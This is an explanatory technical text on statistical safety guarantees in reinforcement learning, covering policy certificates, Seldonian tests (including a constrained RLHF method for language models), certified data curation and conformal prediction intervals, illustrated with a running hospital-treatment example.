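1. In every episode k, the interval contains V(π_k), and Δ_k ≤ ε_k.
2. The certificates become small, in one of two senses. In the *cumulative* version, ε₁ + … + ε_K ≤ F(W, K, δ) for every number of episodes K. In the *mistake* version, for every ε above 0, at most F(W, ε, δ) episodes have a certificate above ε.

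W stands for properties of the environment, such as the number of states.

Without the second condition, a learner in the hospital example could announce for every patient that the value lies between 0 and 12 and the gap is at most 12, which is always true but useless. The sum of these certificates grows by 12 with each patient, and infinitely many of them exceed 1, so they fail both versions of the condition for any useful F. The condition also forces the learner to improve. A valid certificate can't be smaller than the gap, so valid certificates can't stay small if the learner keeps a bad policy.

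The mistake version implies a Uniform-PAC bound with the same F, because any episode with a gap above ε must also have a certificate above ε. The learner must also issue a certificate of ε or less within its first F+1 episodes. If there are no contexts, the hospital can keep the policy from that episode and stop learning.

The cumulative version is weaker, though it still implies a regret bound. Suppose the first K certificates add up to at most √(100K). After 10,000 episodes the sum is at most 1,000 and the average at most 0.1, so at least one policy had a certificate of 0.1 or less. However, large certificates can recur forever if they become rare enough.

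### Two value estimates from one model

Dann and colleagues obtain both certificates from an optimistic algorithm called ORLC (optimistic reinforcement learning with certificates). Like UBEV, it adds an allowance for uncertainty when it plans, and follows the policy with the highest optimistic score. In the same pass, it computes a second score for that policy with the allowance subtracted. On the good event,

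lower score ≤ V(π_k) ≤ V(π*) ≤ upper score.

The two scores are the ends of the return certificate, and the distance between them is ε_k.

In the two-dose example, the low dose had a recorded average of 0.70 with an error bar of 0.07, and the high dose had 1.00 with an error bar of 0.74. Their optimistic scores are 0.77 and 1.74, and the second is capped at 1. The learner picks the high dose and announces that its value is between 0.26 and 1, so its gap is at most 0.74. A doctor who finds that too uncertain can give the low dose instead. Its value is at least 0.63 and no treatment can be worth more than 1, so its gap is at most 0.37.

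If the doctor overrules the learner every time, the learner never gets a fifth record of the high dose, and its next certificate for that dose is just as wide. The second IPOC condition assumes that the learner carries out its policies and sees the results.

When an episode has several steps, the distance between the scores at one step is at most twice the error bar at that step plus the average distance at the next step, weighted by the estimated transition probabilities. A policy therefore gets a wide certificate if it is likely to lead to poorly recorded states, even late in the episode.

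The lower score is harder to justify than the upper one because it concerns π_k, which the learner chose using the same records. One standard remedy allows for the worst error across all the transition probabilities together, which widens the main part of the error bar by a factor of about √S, or about seven for 50 states. Dann and colleagues instead apply their inequalities to the best policy's values, which don't depend on the data, and then correct for the difference between those values and π_k's. The gap between the two scores bounds that difference, so the correction shrinks as the learner improves.

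This also makes the learner faster. Leaving out logarithms, the number of certificates above ε is at most of order

SAH²/ε² + S²AH³/ε.

When ε is below about 1/(SH), the first term dominates, and no algorithm can improve on it in problems whose transition probabilities are the same at every step. But with 50 states, four actions, twelve steps and ε = 0.5, the second term dominates, and the total is about 35 million episodes, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

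A second algorithm, ORLC-SI, handles contexts that affect rewards and transitions linearly. It has only a cumulative bound, and Dann and colleagues prove that it can't have a mistake bound. Their counterexample alternates between two types of patient, each with a different best treatment. The error bar for a rarely used treatment slowly widens, as in the older algorithms with log k in their error bars, so the learner never stops trying the wrong treatment from time to time.

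### What the certificates detected in simulations

In a simulation, the researchers know the best policy, so they can compare each certificate with the true gap. The main experiment has 10 states, 40 actions, five steps and a context of ten numbers that affects the rewards. Four of the context's ten components were rare for the first 2 million episodes, then as common as the others for the next 2 million. A hospital might see a similar change if an outbreak brought in patients unlike those it had treated before.

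Both the gap and the certificates jumped when the contexts changed, and their correlation over the whole run was 0.94. This is good evidence that the certificates rise and fall with the gap, but not that they are close to it, because multiplying every certificate by ten would leave the correlation unchanged. The theorem's bound is too loose to be useful at this scale. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and with the algorithm's regularisation setting at 1, it limits the average certificate over 4 million episodes to about 27, while the gap can never exceed 5.

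The second experiment ran for 8 million episodes of single decisions with 40 options. Some components of the context were rare throughout, and the correlation was 0.88. Dann and colleagues also considered a user who wants to step in whenever the gap exceeds 0.2, with a certificate above 0.2 as the alarm. The gap exceeded 0.2 in just over 42 percent of the episodes with an alarm, so more than half of the alarms were false. On the good event no alarms are missed, because the certificate is above 0.2 whenever the gap is.

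A warning system that measured only how unfamiliar each context is would miss some drops in performance. One experiment demonstrated this by running ORLC on a problem with 100 options and no contexts, so every episode looked the same. The learner's performance still dropped now and then when it tried an inferior option, and its certificates rose at the same times.

### What "per-episode" refers to

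Despite its name, a return certificate bounds the value. Dann and colleagues emphasise this, explaining that because of chance "one in general cannot hope to accurately predict the sum of rewards directly". A certificate is specific to one episode's policy and context, but the value it bounds is still an average over everything that could happen to a patient with that context.

If the treatment that succeeds for 80 percent of patients has about 34,500 recorded uses with that success rate, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error bar of 0.01 at δ = 0.001. The hospital can announce a value of at least 0.79 before each new patient, and the announcement is correct every time. The treatment still fails for one patient in five, but these failures are not evidence against the certificate.

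With rewards of 1 and 0, the certificate also limits the failure probability, here to 21 percent. With other rewards the limit can be much looser. If the certified value is an average of at least 9 of 12 steps in the target range, and a failure means fewer than four, up to a third of patients could fail. The average would still be nine if a third of patients spent three steps in the range and the rest spent all twelve.

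### One δ for every episode, or one for each

The IPOC definition places "every episode" inside the probability:

Pr( Δ_k ≤ ε_k for every k ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Steier introduces certificates by reference to this work but defines them one episode at a time:

for each k, Pr( Δ_k ≤ ε_k ) ≥ 1 − δ.

His version also averages the gap over starting states, so it is less specific to the patient. The change in the position of "every" matters more. Over 1,000 episodes with δ = 0.01, the two forms allow the following:

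| | One δ for all episodes | A δ for each episode |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of invalid certificates | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| Chance of at least one invalid certificate | at most 1% | up to 100% |

The expected numbers are the same because the stronger form allows all 1,000 certificates to be wrong in 1 percent of learning runs, though none is wrong in the other 99 percent. Under the weaker form, almost every run could contain about ten invalid certificates. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one invalid certificate in a run would be 99.996 percent. In practice, successive certificates share most of their records, so errors would tend to cluster.

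The difference is greatest when someone acts on the certificates. Steier recommends deploying the current policy once its certificate falls below a tolerance, so the data determine which certificate the hospital relies on. Suppose a learner's gap stays at 0.5, and in each episode it independently announces 0.6 with probability 99 percent and 0.1 with probability 1 percent. Each certificate is then valid with probability 99 percent. But a hospital that waits for a certificate below 0.2 will deploy the policy after about 100 episodes on average, and the certificate it relies on will always be false.

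Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that a series of intervals is valid at all times simultaneously with probability 1−δ if and only if it is valid with that probability at whatever time the user chooses to stop, by any rule. This kind of decision therefore requires the stronger form. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) likewise identifies whether "for all" is inside or outside the probability statement as the key difference from ordinary confidence intervals.

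The stronger guarantee requires only moderately wider error bars. For 1,000 planned episodes, the hospital could give each certificate an error probability of 0.00001, which widens a Hoeffding error bar by 58 percent compared with 0.01. For an unlimited number of episodes, Howard and colleagues construct intervals that stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones over sample sizes spanning five orders of magnitude. ORLC's error bars come from one of their theorems, so its certificates have the stronger guarantee.

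Even the stronger form limits only the chance that a learning run produces a false certificate, not the share of reassuring certificates that are false. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) measured this share for a different kind of certificate. Its method selects recorded episodes to train on and checks a sample of 200 labelled episodes. If the check succeeds, the method certifies that at most 25 percent of the selected episodes are unsafe. The chance of issuing a false certificate is at most 10 percent.

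They repeated the check with about 6,000 different samples per task. On one robot-navigation task, the method issued 3,891 certificates, and 7 percent were false. On a harder task it issued only 283, and nearly all were false, because the selection didn't meet the standard and only a misleading sample could produce a certificate. The guarantee still held on both tasks, because it limits false certificates to 5 percent of all samples, or about 300 per task.

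The second IPOC condition prevents this if the hospital is willing to wait. In the mistake version, the certificate falls below any given tolerance with probability at least 1−δ. Nearly every run therefore ends in deployment, and the share of deployments based on a false certificate is at most δ/(1−δ), or 1.01 percent for δ = 0.01.

### When the data are fixed

An offline learner produces one policy, so it needs only one set of certificates, such as the pessimistic lower bound on value for each starting state. If 1,000 patients start in the same state, they all receive the same certificate, which is valid for all of them or for none. For these patients, saying that every certificate is valid with a given probability is therefore the same as saying that, with that probability, every certificate is valid.

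A certificate for the gap also needs an upper limit on the best policy's value. In the two-dose example, the offline learner can certify the same upper bound of 0.37 on the gap for the low dose, but this bound can't shrink without more records of the high dose. The second IPOC condition has no counterpart in the offline setting, and the width of the certificate depends on how well the file covers the alternatives.

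The hospital also can't rely on a standard evaluation method to assess the learned policy on the same file. Dann and colleagues point out that methods for evaluating a fixed policy give little or no guarantee when the policy was computed from the evaluation data. The pessimistic bound avoids this problem because its good event covers every state and action, whichever policy the learner chooses.

### Certificates for more than the average

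Dann and colleagues left certificates that account for variation in outcomes, such as bounds on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), to future work. Two of them soon joined Keramati and Tamkin on *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (2019), which developed an algorithm that explores to find a policy with a good CVaR. The algorithm shifts probability from the worst returns to the best ones, which encourages exploration by making untested policies look attractive. The resulting estimate is an upper bound on CVaR, but a hospital worried about its worst cases needs a lower bound.

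*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) provides lower bounds for a fixed policy when someone may tamper with its observations. It estimates an exponential measure of the return from repeated trial episodes. Measures of this kind can limit bad outcomes much more tightly than an average can. Suppose the hospital could certify that

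−log E[e^(−X)] ≥ 9,

where X is the number of steps in the target range. By Markov's inequality, the chance of three steps or fewer would be at most e^(3−9), or 0.25 percent, whereas a certified average of 9 allowed a third. The policy that gives a third of patients three steps and the rest twelve scores only about 4.1 on this measure.

*Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) uses logged data to bound the entire distribution of returns under a policy. The bounds on the distribution's mean, quantiles and CVaR hold simultaneously with high probability. The bounds also cover the probability that an episode's return falls below a chosen threshold, which is the per-episode failure probability p if the threshold defines failure.

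*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) bounds the chance that an episode violates a safety constraint under the learner's policy at a given time t. It uses δ for the confidence itself, so a larger δ is better. The guarantee covers only one t, so a user who checks many successive policies has the same problem as with Steier's definition.

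Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, give a bound on violations that users can know before they train the new policy. They first run an existing safe policy for N episodes. If none violates the safety requirement, then with confidence 1−β the chance of a violation in a new episode is at most the α for which (1−α)^N = β. For 1,000 clean episodes and β = 0.01, α is 0.46 percent. They then restrict the new policy so that no action is ever more than c times as likely as under the old one. Over T steps, its chance of a violation is at most

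α · c^T.

With twelve steps, the limit is 1.4 percent for c = 1.1 and 60 percent for c = 1.5. With 100 steps, it is above 100 percent even for c = 1.1. A single β covers every policy that respects the restriction, including those the learner tries during training, because the only random sample comes from the old policy. The limit doesn't shrink as the learner gains experience, so this method has no equivalent of the second IPOC condition.

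## Safety tests that may refuse to return a policy

A policy certificate leaves people to decide whether the policy is good enough to use. Some offline algorithms have that decision built in. They test the policy they have learned against a limit on harm, and if it fails the test, they return no policy at all. Thomas and colleagues named such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy their condition

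Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where, as before, g is above zero if a(D), the policy learned from dataset D, is unacceptable.

### One candidate, tested on fresh records

A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. It splits the dataset into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose one candidate policy, which should perform well and also be likely to pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to compute an upper bound on g for the candidate. The bound holds with probability at least 1−δ.
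4. If the bound is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the hospital can keep its existing treatment.

Suppose a hospital will accept a new treatment only if it fails for at most 25 percent of patients, so that g is the failure rate minus 0.25. The hospital sets aside 500 of its 1,000 logged uses for the test. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 0.055 to the recorded failure rate, so the treatment passes if at most 97 of the 500 uses failed. A treatment with a true failure rate of 20 percent is acceptable but passes only about 39 percent of the time. One with a true failure rate slightly above 25 percent passes about 0.2 percent of the time, far below the 5 percent that δ allows.

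Student's t-test gives a tighter bound and would accept up to 109 failures. The acceptable treatment then passes about 86 percent of the time. But the unacceptable one passes slightly more than 5 percent of the time, because the t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations *quasi-Seldonian*.

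The split prevents the error in the earlier example, where at least one of 100 unsafe policies was almost certain to look safe. A Seldonian algorithm might still choose one of the 100 as its candidate, but that policy then faces a single test on records not used to choose it, which it has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. This limit no longer holds if the hospital responds to each refusal by testing another candidate on the same 500 records.

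An algorithm that always returns "no solution found" satisfies the condition too. Thomas and colleagues therefore also ask designers to maximise a measure of usefulness, which should give such an algorithm a low score.

### An average inside the test

While δ refers to the dataset, g is often an average over episodes. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), present a reinforcement learning algorithm in which g compares two such averages. If the user labels each recorded episode by whether it contains a bad outcome, g is the new policy's probability of a bad outcome minus the old policy's. A hospital whose current treatment fails for 20 percent of patients can therefore receive a new one that also fails for 20 percent, whatever the value of δ.

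The Seldonian algorithm was tested on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy set the insulin dose before each meal, an episode was one day, and g measured the increase in the average prevalence of low blood sugar. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its objective penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve on the initial policy with one to five months of data. A trial counted as a failure only if the returned policy raised the average, so blood sugar could still fall too low on individual days in a successful trial.

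Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the same method to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. The language model is the policy, and an episode consists of one prompt, x, and one response, y.

Their method uses a *cost model*, C, which learns from pairs of responses that people have compared for harmfulness and gives higher numbers to more harmful responses. The measure in the safety condition is

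g = E[ C(x,y) ] − τ,

where τ is a threshold. The method trains a candidate to be helpful while keeping its average cost, plus a safety margin, below τ. It then applies a t-test to the candidate's costs on prompts held back from training, and returns the candidate only if the upper bound on g is at most zero.

δ limits the probability that the method returns a language model whose average cost is above τ. It does not limit the share of harmful responses. Suppose that τ is 0, and that the cost model also counts a single response as harmful if its cost is above 0. If 90 percent of responses cost −5 and the other 10 percent cost 20, the average is −2.5. The language model is then acceptable even though one response in ten is harmful. In the experiments of Chittepu and colleagues, about 1 to 3 percent of the responses from language models trained with their method were on the harmful side of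 this line.

δ doesn't cover errors in the cost model either. The training objective for C depends only on the difference between the costs of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the human comparisons equally well, so they do not determine where zero should be. The guarantee also assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that this can fail, for example when users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

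To check the guarantee, they ran the method 30 times with δ = 0.1, each time on 1,000 prompts resampled from their data. All 30 candidates passed the test, and all were acceptable on a large held-out dataset. If the method returned an unacceptable language model 10 percent of the time, the chance of getting none in 30 independent runs would be about 4 percent. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 10 percent for this task, but they provide little evidence about refusal, because no candidate failed the test.

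Another experiment compared the method with an earlier one that has no safety test, at five thresholds from 0 down to −12. The earlier method exceeded the two strictest thresholds, while the newer one met all five. With only one run per threshold, the experiment can't show how often either method fails.

### Errors among the policies that pass

The proof by Chittepu and colleagues shows how refusal affects the meaning of δ. They set g to zero for "no solution found", so a refusal never counts as an error. The algorithm makes an error only if the candidate is unacceptable and the upper bound on its g is nevertheless zero or less. In that case the bound is below the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. Therefore

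Pr( returned and unacceptable ) ≤ δ.

A hospital that has received a policy needs a different probability, the chance that the policy is unacceptable given that it passed. By the definition of conditional probability,

Pr( unacceptable | returned ) = Pr( returned and unacceptable ) / Pr( returned ) ≤ δ / Pr( returned ).

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each collect a dataset in the same way and run the algorithm with δ = 0.1. On average, at most 100 of them receive an unacceptable policy. How much this reassures the hospitals that receive one depends on how many others are refused:

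| Hospitals that receive a policy | Most that can be unacceptable | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 250 | 100 | 40% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% |

The true share of passes that are errors can be much lower than the formula's limit. In the Hoeffding example, the treatment that fails for 20 percent of patients is acceptable, so none of its passes are errors, but the formula only limits the share to 0.05/0.39, or about 13 percent. For the treatment that fails for slightly more than 25 percent, every pass is an error.

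Lowering δ tightens the bound less than proportionally, because it also makes the test harder to pass. With δ = 0.01, the acceptable treatment passes only about 17 percent of the time, so the bound is about 6 percent, roughly half its value at δ = 0.05.

### Certifying the training data

The false certificates in Haroon and Fleming's experiments are errors of this kind. Their method, Certified Safety Curation, tests the data used for training instead of the finished policy. It is meant for cases where nobody can write down the cost of every step, but people can say which of two short clips looks safer and whether a whole episode went over a safety budget.

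The tasks involve simulated robots that build up costs by moving too fast or entering hazards. An episode is unsafe if its total cost exceeds the budget, which is 20 or 25 in the main tasks. A neural network learns from 1,000 pairs of clips to give each state a safety score, and the method ranks the recorded episodes by their average score. It then draws 200 episodes at random and obtains one label for each, recording whether it went over budget.

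The method first tests the top 15 percent of episodes, which usually include about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes. If at most four of 30 are unsafe, this selection passes, because if more than 25 percent of the selection were unsafe, a sample of 30 would contain four or fewer unsafe episodes less than 10 percent of the time. The method then tests the top 20 percent, the top 25 percent and so on up to 70 percent. It stops at the first selection that fails and certifies the last one that passed. If the top 15 percent fail, it issues no certificate.

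Testing up to twelve selections with the same labels does not raise the error rate above 10 percent. The method can certify a selection with too many unsafe episodes only if it passes the first such selection it reaches, and the chance of that is at most 10 percent. The scores must be fixed before the method draws the 200 episodes, for the same reason that a Seldonian algorithm splits its data.

Finally, the method trains a policy to imitate the selected episodes. Without a certificate, it still trains on a cautiously small selection, which it reports as uncertified. A refusal therefore leaves the hospital or robot maker with an uncertified policy, whereas a Seldonian algorithm would return no policy.

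Haroon and Fleming checked the error rate by redrawing the labelled sample 2,000 times for each combination of task, trained scorer and sample size, on 14 tasks. The highest rate of false certificates was 0.078 of all samples, below the limit of 0.1. For four of the tasks, with 200 labels, the shares among the certificates were as follows:

| Task | Samples that led to a certificate | Certificates that were false | Limit from δ/Pr(certify) |
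|---|---|---|---|
| CarRun | almost 100% | under 1% | 10% |
| Walker2d | 49% | under 1% | 20% |
| HalfCheetah | 24% | 20% | 42% |
| Ant | 0.4% | 100% | 100% |

On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, even the highest-scoring episodes were unsafe too often, so only 25 of 6,000 samples led to a certificate, and all 25 certificates were false. Haroon and Fleming prove that when every available selection exceeds the 25 percent ceiling, the chance of a certificate is at most δ, however many labels the user collects. If the best selection is only just under the ceiling, more labels help, but the user may need many. In one car-navigation task, where about 21 percent of the best selection was unsafe, it took 1,064 labels to get a certificate half the time.

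Someone with a single sample can't redraw it thousands of times to measure how often the method issues certificates, so Haroon and Fleming estimate that rate from the labels already collected. They estimate the unsafe share of the top 15 percent, calculate how often such a selection would pass, and divide δ by a cautious version of that rate.

The estimated limit was at least as high as the true share of false certificates in all 24 combinations of task and scorer where at least a tenth of samples led to a certificate. It was too low in 15 of the other 16. On Ant, the limit averaged 73 percent, although every certificate was false. A certificate appears only when the sample looks unusually clean, and that same sample makes certificates seem more common than they are. The estimate is therefore least reliable where a certificate is most likely to be false.

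### From a training set to deployed episodes

Haroon and Fleming report three numbers that a reader could easily take for the failure rate of the policy:

| Number | What it limits | What the share or probability is over |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1 | The chance of issuing a false certificate | Possible samples of 200 labelled episodes |
| α = 0.25 | The unsafe share of a correctly certified selection | Recorded episodes in the training set |
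| 0.224 | The chance that a new episode goes over budget | New episodes, pooled over 15 tasks and five training runs per task |

Only 0.224 describes episodes under the learned policies, and it does not follow from the other two. Haroon and Fleming ran each policy for 100 new episodes, counted those over budget across all 75 policies, and calculated an exact binomial upper limit at 90 percent confidence. That limit has its own δ of 0.1, which applies to the draw of the new episodes. With 7,500 episodes, the limit is less than one percentage point above the observed share.

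The figure applies to an episode from a randomly chosen task and training run and is not a limit for any particular policy. It includes policies trained on uncertified selections, which were the majority because the method issued certificates on only four of the 15 tasks. The corresponding limits for single tasks, which still combine five training runs, range from 0.5 percent on Ant to 86.7 percent on PointCircle2, another navigation task.

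Ant therefore has the lowest limit on deployed failures, although its training data was almost never certified and any certification was a mistake. A policy that imitates many episodes can avoid the unsafe behaviour found in some of them. The labels also count an episode one unit over budget as fully unsafe, so a selection can fail the test even when its episodes are, on average, well within budget.

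The opposite happened on Swimmer, where the robot also has to stay below a speed limit. Of the selected episodes, 14.5 percent were unsafe, which is under the ceiling of 25 percent, but the policies that imitated them had an average cost of 58.9, against a budget of 20. This is evidence that a training set can meet the certified standard and still produce an unsafe policy. It is not a case of a false certificate, because Swimmer is not among Haroon and Fleming's four certified tasks, although they call the selection a "certified composition" in one passage.

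The small selection may have been part of the problem, since the average cost fell to 14.6 when Haroon and Fleming used a larger selection from the same ranking. But policies trained only on episodes within the budget still exceeded it on three tasks, including Swimmer, where their average cost was 36.8.

A small error in imitation can take a robot into situations that the recorded episodes rarely contain, where it makes further errors. Haroon and Fleming give a standard bound for this effect:

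policy's average cost ≤ selection's average cost + 2T²·c·ε.

T is the number of steps, c is the highest cost of a step, and ε is the average difference between the policy's choices and those in the selected data. With 1,000 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and an ε of only 0.001, the last term is 2,000. No episode can cost more than 1,000, so the bound is useless for episodes this long.

The result can also vary between training runs. On PointCircle1, where the budget is 25, three of the five policies had average costs between 4.7 and 7.3, while the other two averaged 27.6 and 59.1. Across all the tasks, the size of a selection and its unsafe share gave little indication of which policies would have high costs. Haroon and Fleming found the two over-budget policies by running each policy for 2,000 more episodes, which is easy in a simulator but may be unacceptable when each episode involves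 treating a patient.

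## Prediction intervals for the return of a single new episode

Haroon and Fleming ran their policies for thousands of new episodes to measure how often the policies failed. A hospital that can't do this can use old episodes to predict how a new patient will fare. *Conformal prediction* turns any prediction into a range that contains the actual outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) explain in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* that a confidence interval gives a range for an average, while a prediction interval is meant to contain an individual outcome.

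### Ranking the errors on old episodes

Suppose first that the hospital's records come from the policy it will go on using. *Split conformal prediction*, the simplest version of the method, then works as follows:

1. The hospital divides its records into a training set and a calibration set of 99 episodes.
2. It uses the training set to fit a model that predicts a patient's return from their condition on admission.
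3. It gives each calibration episode a score, here the predicted return minus the actual one. A high score means that the patient did much worse than the model predicted.
4. It ranks the 99 scores. For an error rate α of 10 percent, the cut-off is the 90th smallest.
5. For a new patient, it subtracts the cut-off from the predicted return.

If the cut-off is 3 and the model predicts 9 steps in the target range, the lower limit for this patient is 6. Scoring by absolute error would give an upper limit as well.

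The method relies on *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the episodes doesn't affect their joint probability. The new patient's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all the scores, old and new. It has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case it doesn't exceed the cut-off. For n calibration episodes, the cut-off is the score with rank (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. If no scores tie, the probability of a correct limit is between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1). With only eight episodes and α = 0.1, the required rank is nine, which is more than the number of scores, so the cut-off is infinite and the limit excludes nothing.

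If the prediction model is poor, its errors will be large and the limits low, but the limits will still be correct at least 90 percent of the time.

More data can't shrink a prediction interval to a point. If a treatment succeeds for 80 percent of patients and nothing distinguishes one patient from another, a 90 percent prediction for the next patient has to include both success and failure.

With a prediction interval, α does bound how often a single episode's return falls below the reported lower limit. But the hospital chooses only this probability, and the data determine the lower limit. If the hospital defines failure as fewer than four steps in the target range, setting α to 0.1 does not guarantee that at most 10% of episodes fail, because the method may give a lower limit of two.

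### Records from a different policy

If the hospital wants to predict returns under a new policy, its old episodes and the next one are no longer exchangeable. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, deal with this for episodes of a single decision. They give each calibration record a weight,

w(x,y) = P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x),

where x describes the patient and y is the outcome. An outcome that is twice as likely under the new policy counts double. The cut-off is now the score at which the running total of weights reaches 90 percent.

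The total weight includes a weight for the new episode, whose score is unknown and so is treated as infinite. Suppose the 99 calibration weights add up to 99, and a possible outcome for the new patient has a weight of 25. That is about 20 percent of the total, so the running total can't reach 90 percent at any finite score, and the interval has to include that outcome.

Taufiq and colleagues estimate the weights from a model of the outcomes and a model of the old policy. Errors in the weights lower the guaranteed coverage from 1−α to 1−α−Δ, where Δ is half the average absolute error. Taufiq and colleagues also assume that no hidden factor influenced both treatment and outcome, and the two policies must overlap enough for the weights to be reliable.

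In a simulation with four possible actions and 5,000 calibration records, the new policy was moved away from the old one in two steps. The weighted intervals contained 90, 90 and 91 percent of new outcomes, against a target of 90, and their average length grew only from 9.1 to 10.0. Without weights, coverage fell from 90 to 87 and then 85 percent. A competing method that ignored individual features covered 94 percent at the largest shift, but its intervals averaged 43 in length.

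Ignoring the change of policy can also make intervals too wide. On website recommendation data, coverage for the unweighted method, which ignores the change, rose to 96 percent as the policies differed more, while coverage for the weighted method stayed between 89 and 91 percent.

### Ratios that multiply over time

Episodes with many steps make the weights much harder to estimate. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the weight for a given starting state and return is an average over logged episodes with that start and return. Each episode contributes the product, over all its steps, of the new policy's probability for the recorded action divided by the old policy's.

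In the earlier example of doctors who tossed a coin at each of twelve steps, suppose the new policy picks the first treatment 90 percent of the time. Each use of the first treatment multiplies the ratio by 1.8, and each use of the second multiplies it by 0.2. An episode that uses the first treatment at all twelve steps has a ratio of about 1,157. About 28 percent of episodes under the new policy are like this, but the hospital's file will probably contain none. If it contains one, that patient will have a very large influence on the estimate.

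Foffano and colleagues say their intervals predict a policy's value, which they define as its expected total reward. But their calculations use the sum of rewards in one episode, so the intervals cover the returns of individual episodes.

They also improve the scores by using a separate cut-off for each end of the interval. A common score uses one cut-off for both ends, which keeps the interval centred on the old policy's typical return. If the old policy usually gives about six steps in the target range and the new one gives nine to eleven, the interval has to stretch from one to eleven. With separate cut-offs, it can move upwards instead.

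Their experiments simulate a shop that decides each day how much stock to order. The old policy chose at random 40 percent of the time and otherwise made the best choice, while the new policies chose at random between 15 and 65 percent of the time. At 65 percent, the ratio for a single episode can reach about 16,500 over 20 days and 270 million over 40. With 20 days and a 90 percent target, the usual score kept its coverage by using wide intervals, and the separate cut-offs gave narrower ones. A method without a conformal guarantee lost coverage quickly as the policies diverged, especially over 40 days.

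### Selecting records that resemble the new policy

Zhang and colleagues avoid modelling the outcomes by choosing which records to keep. Suppose the doctors gave treatment A to 80 percent of patients and B to 20 percent, while the new policy would give each to half. Simply drawing a treatment from the new policy for each record, and keeping the record if the two treatments match, would leave the proportions unchanged. It would keep half the records of each treatment, so 80 percent of the selected patients would still have received A.

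The imaginary treatments should instead come from a *pseudo-policy*, whose probabilities are proportional to the new policy's divided by the old one's. The ratio is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, for A and 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, for B, so the pseudo-policy picks A 20 percent of the time and B 80 percent. A record of A is therefore kept with probability 0.2 and a record of B with probability 0.8. The kept records of each treatment make up 16 percent of the original file, which gives the equal mix that the new policy would produce. A further weight corrects for some kinds of patients being more likely to be kept than others.

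These intervals have at least their stated coverage at any sample size if the hospital knows the probabilities with which its doctors chose treatments, as in a randomised trial. If the hospital has to estimate those probabilities, the guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity. A wrong model of the outcomes makes the intervals less precise but doesn't invalidate them. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, however, a wrong model reduced the coverage of the method that Taufiq and colleagues use.

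The selection wastes more data as the number of steps grows. In the example, it keeps 32 percent of records after one decision. If the same probabilities applied at twelve steps, it would keep about one record in a million. Repeating the random selection and combining the resulting intervals makes better use of the data, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method remains inefficient over long horizons. They tested it on simulated problems with up to five steps.

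Zhang and colleagues' main real-world example has one decision per user. A short-video company wanted to know which users should see a pop-up recommending its search function. Its data came from an experiment with two million daily users, so the old policy's probabilities were known. The researchers used half the data to learn a new policy and the other half to build and test prediction intervals for how often users would search. Four versions of the method had coverage of 89.6 to 91.0 percent, against a target of 90 percent.

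### Processes without a final step

Some processes have no fixed end, and no record then contains a complete return. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, construct a substitute from k recorded rewards and a prediction of the rest:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏG.

Here γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards, and G is a random draw from a learned model of the returns that could follow the state reached after k steps. Since only k actions come from the old policy, the weights involve k ratios instead of an unlimited number. (They also correct for differences between the recorded states and those in which new episodes start.)

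As the number of calibration records grows, coverage is at least 1−α minus two error terms, one from the estimated weights and the other from the model of future returns. The second is proportional to γ^(k/2), where k is the number of recorded rewards, so for γ = 0.8, increasing k from one to eight cuts it by more than half. But the weights become harder to estimate as k increases.

In a simulated process with two states, Gan and colleagues used 400 recorded sequences of 30 steps to predict returns under a changed policy. With a target of 90 percent, the averages over 100 runs were:

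| Recorded rewards used, k | Coverage | Average interval length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 7.57 |
| 2 | 91% | 8.13 |
| 3 | 92% | 8.47 |
| 5 | 93% | 8.90 |
| 8 | 94% | 9.26 |

Coverage was also close to 90 percent on Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. These results depend partly on a setting that controls how the method combines intervals from repeated samples. At k = 2, changing the setting across its range moved coverage in the two-state process from 91 to 96 percent. Gan and colleagues tuned it using long simulated episodes that gave the true returns almost exactly, so a hospital without a simulator would have to choose the setting some other way.

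### When the same data choose the policy

All these methods assume that the policy doesn't depend on the calibration data. If a hospital used those data to compute a lower limit for each of several policies and adopted the policy with the highest limit, that limit would be too high.

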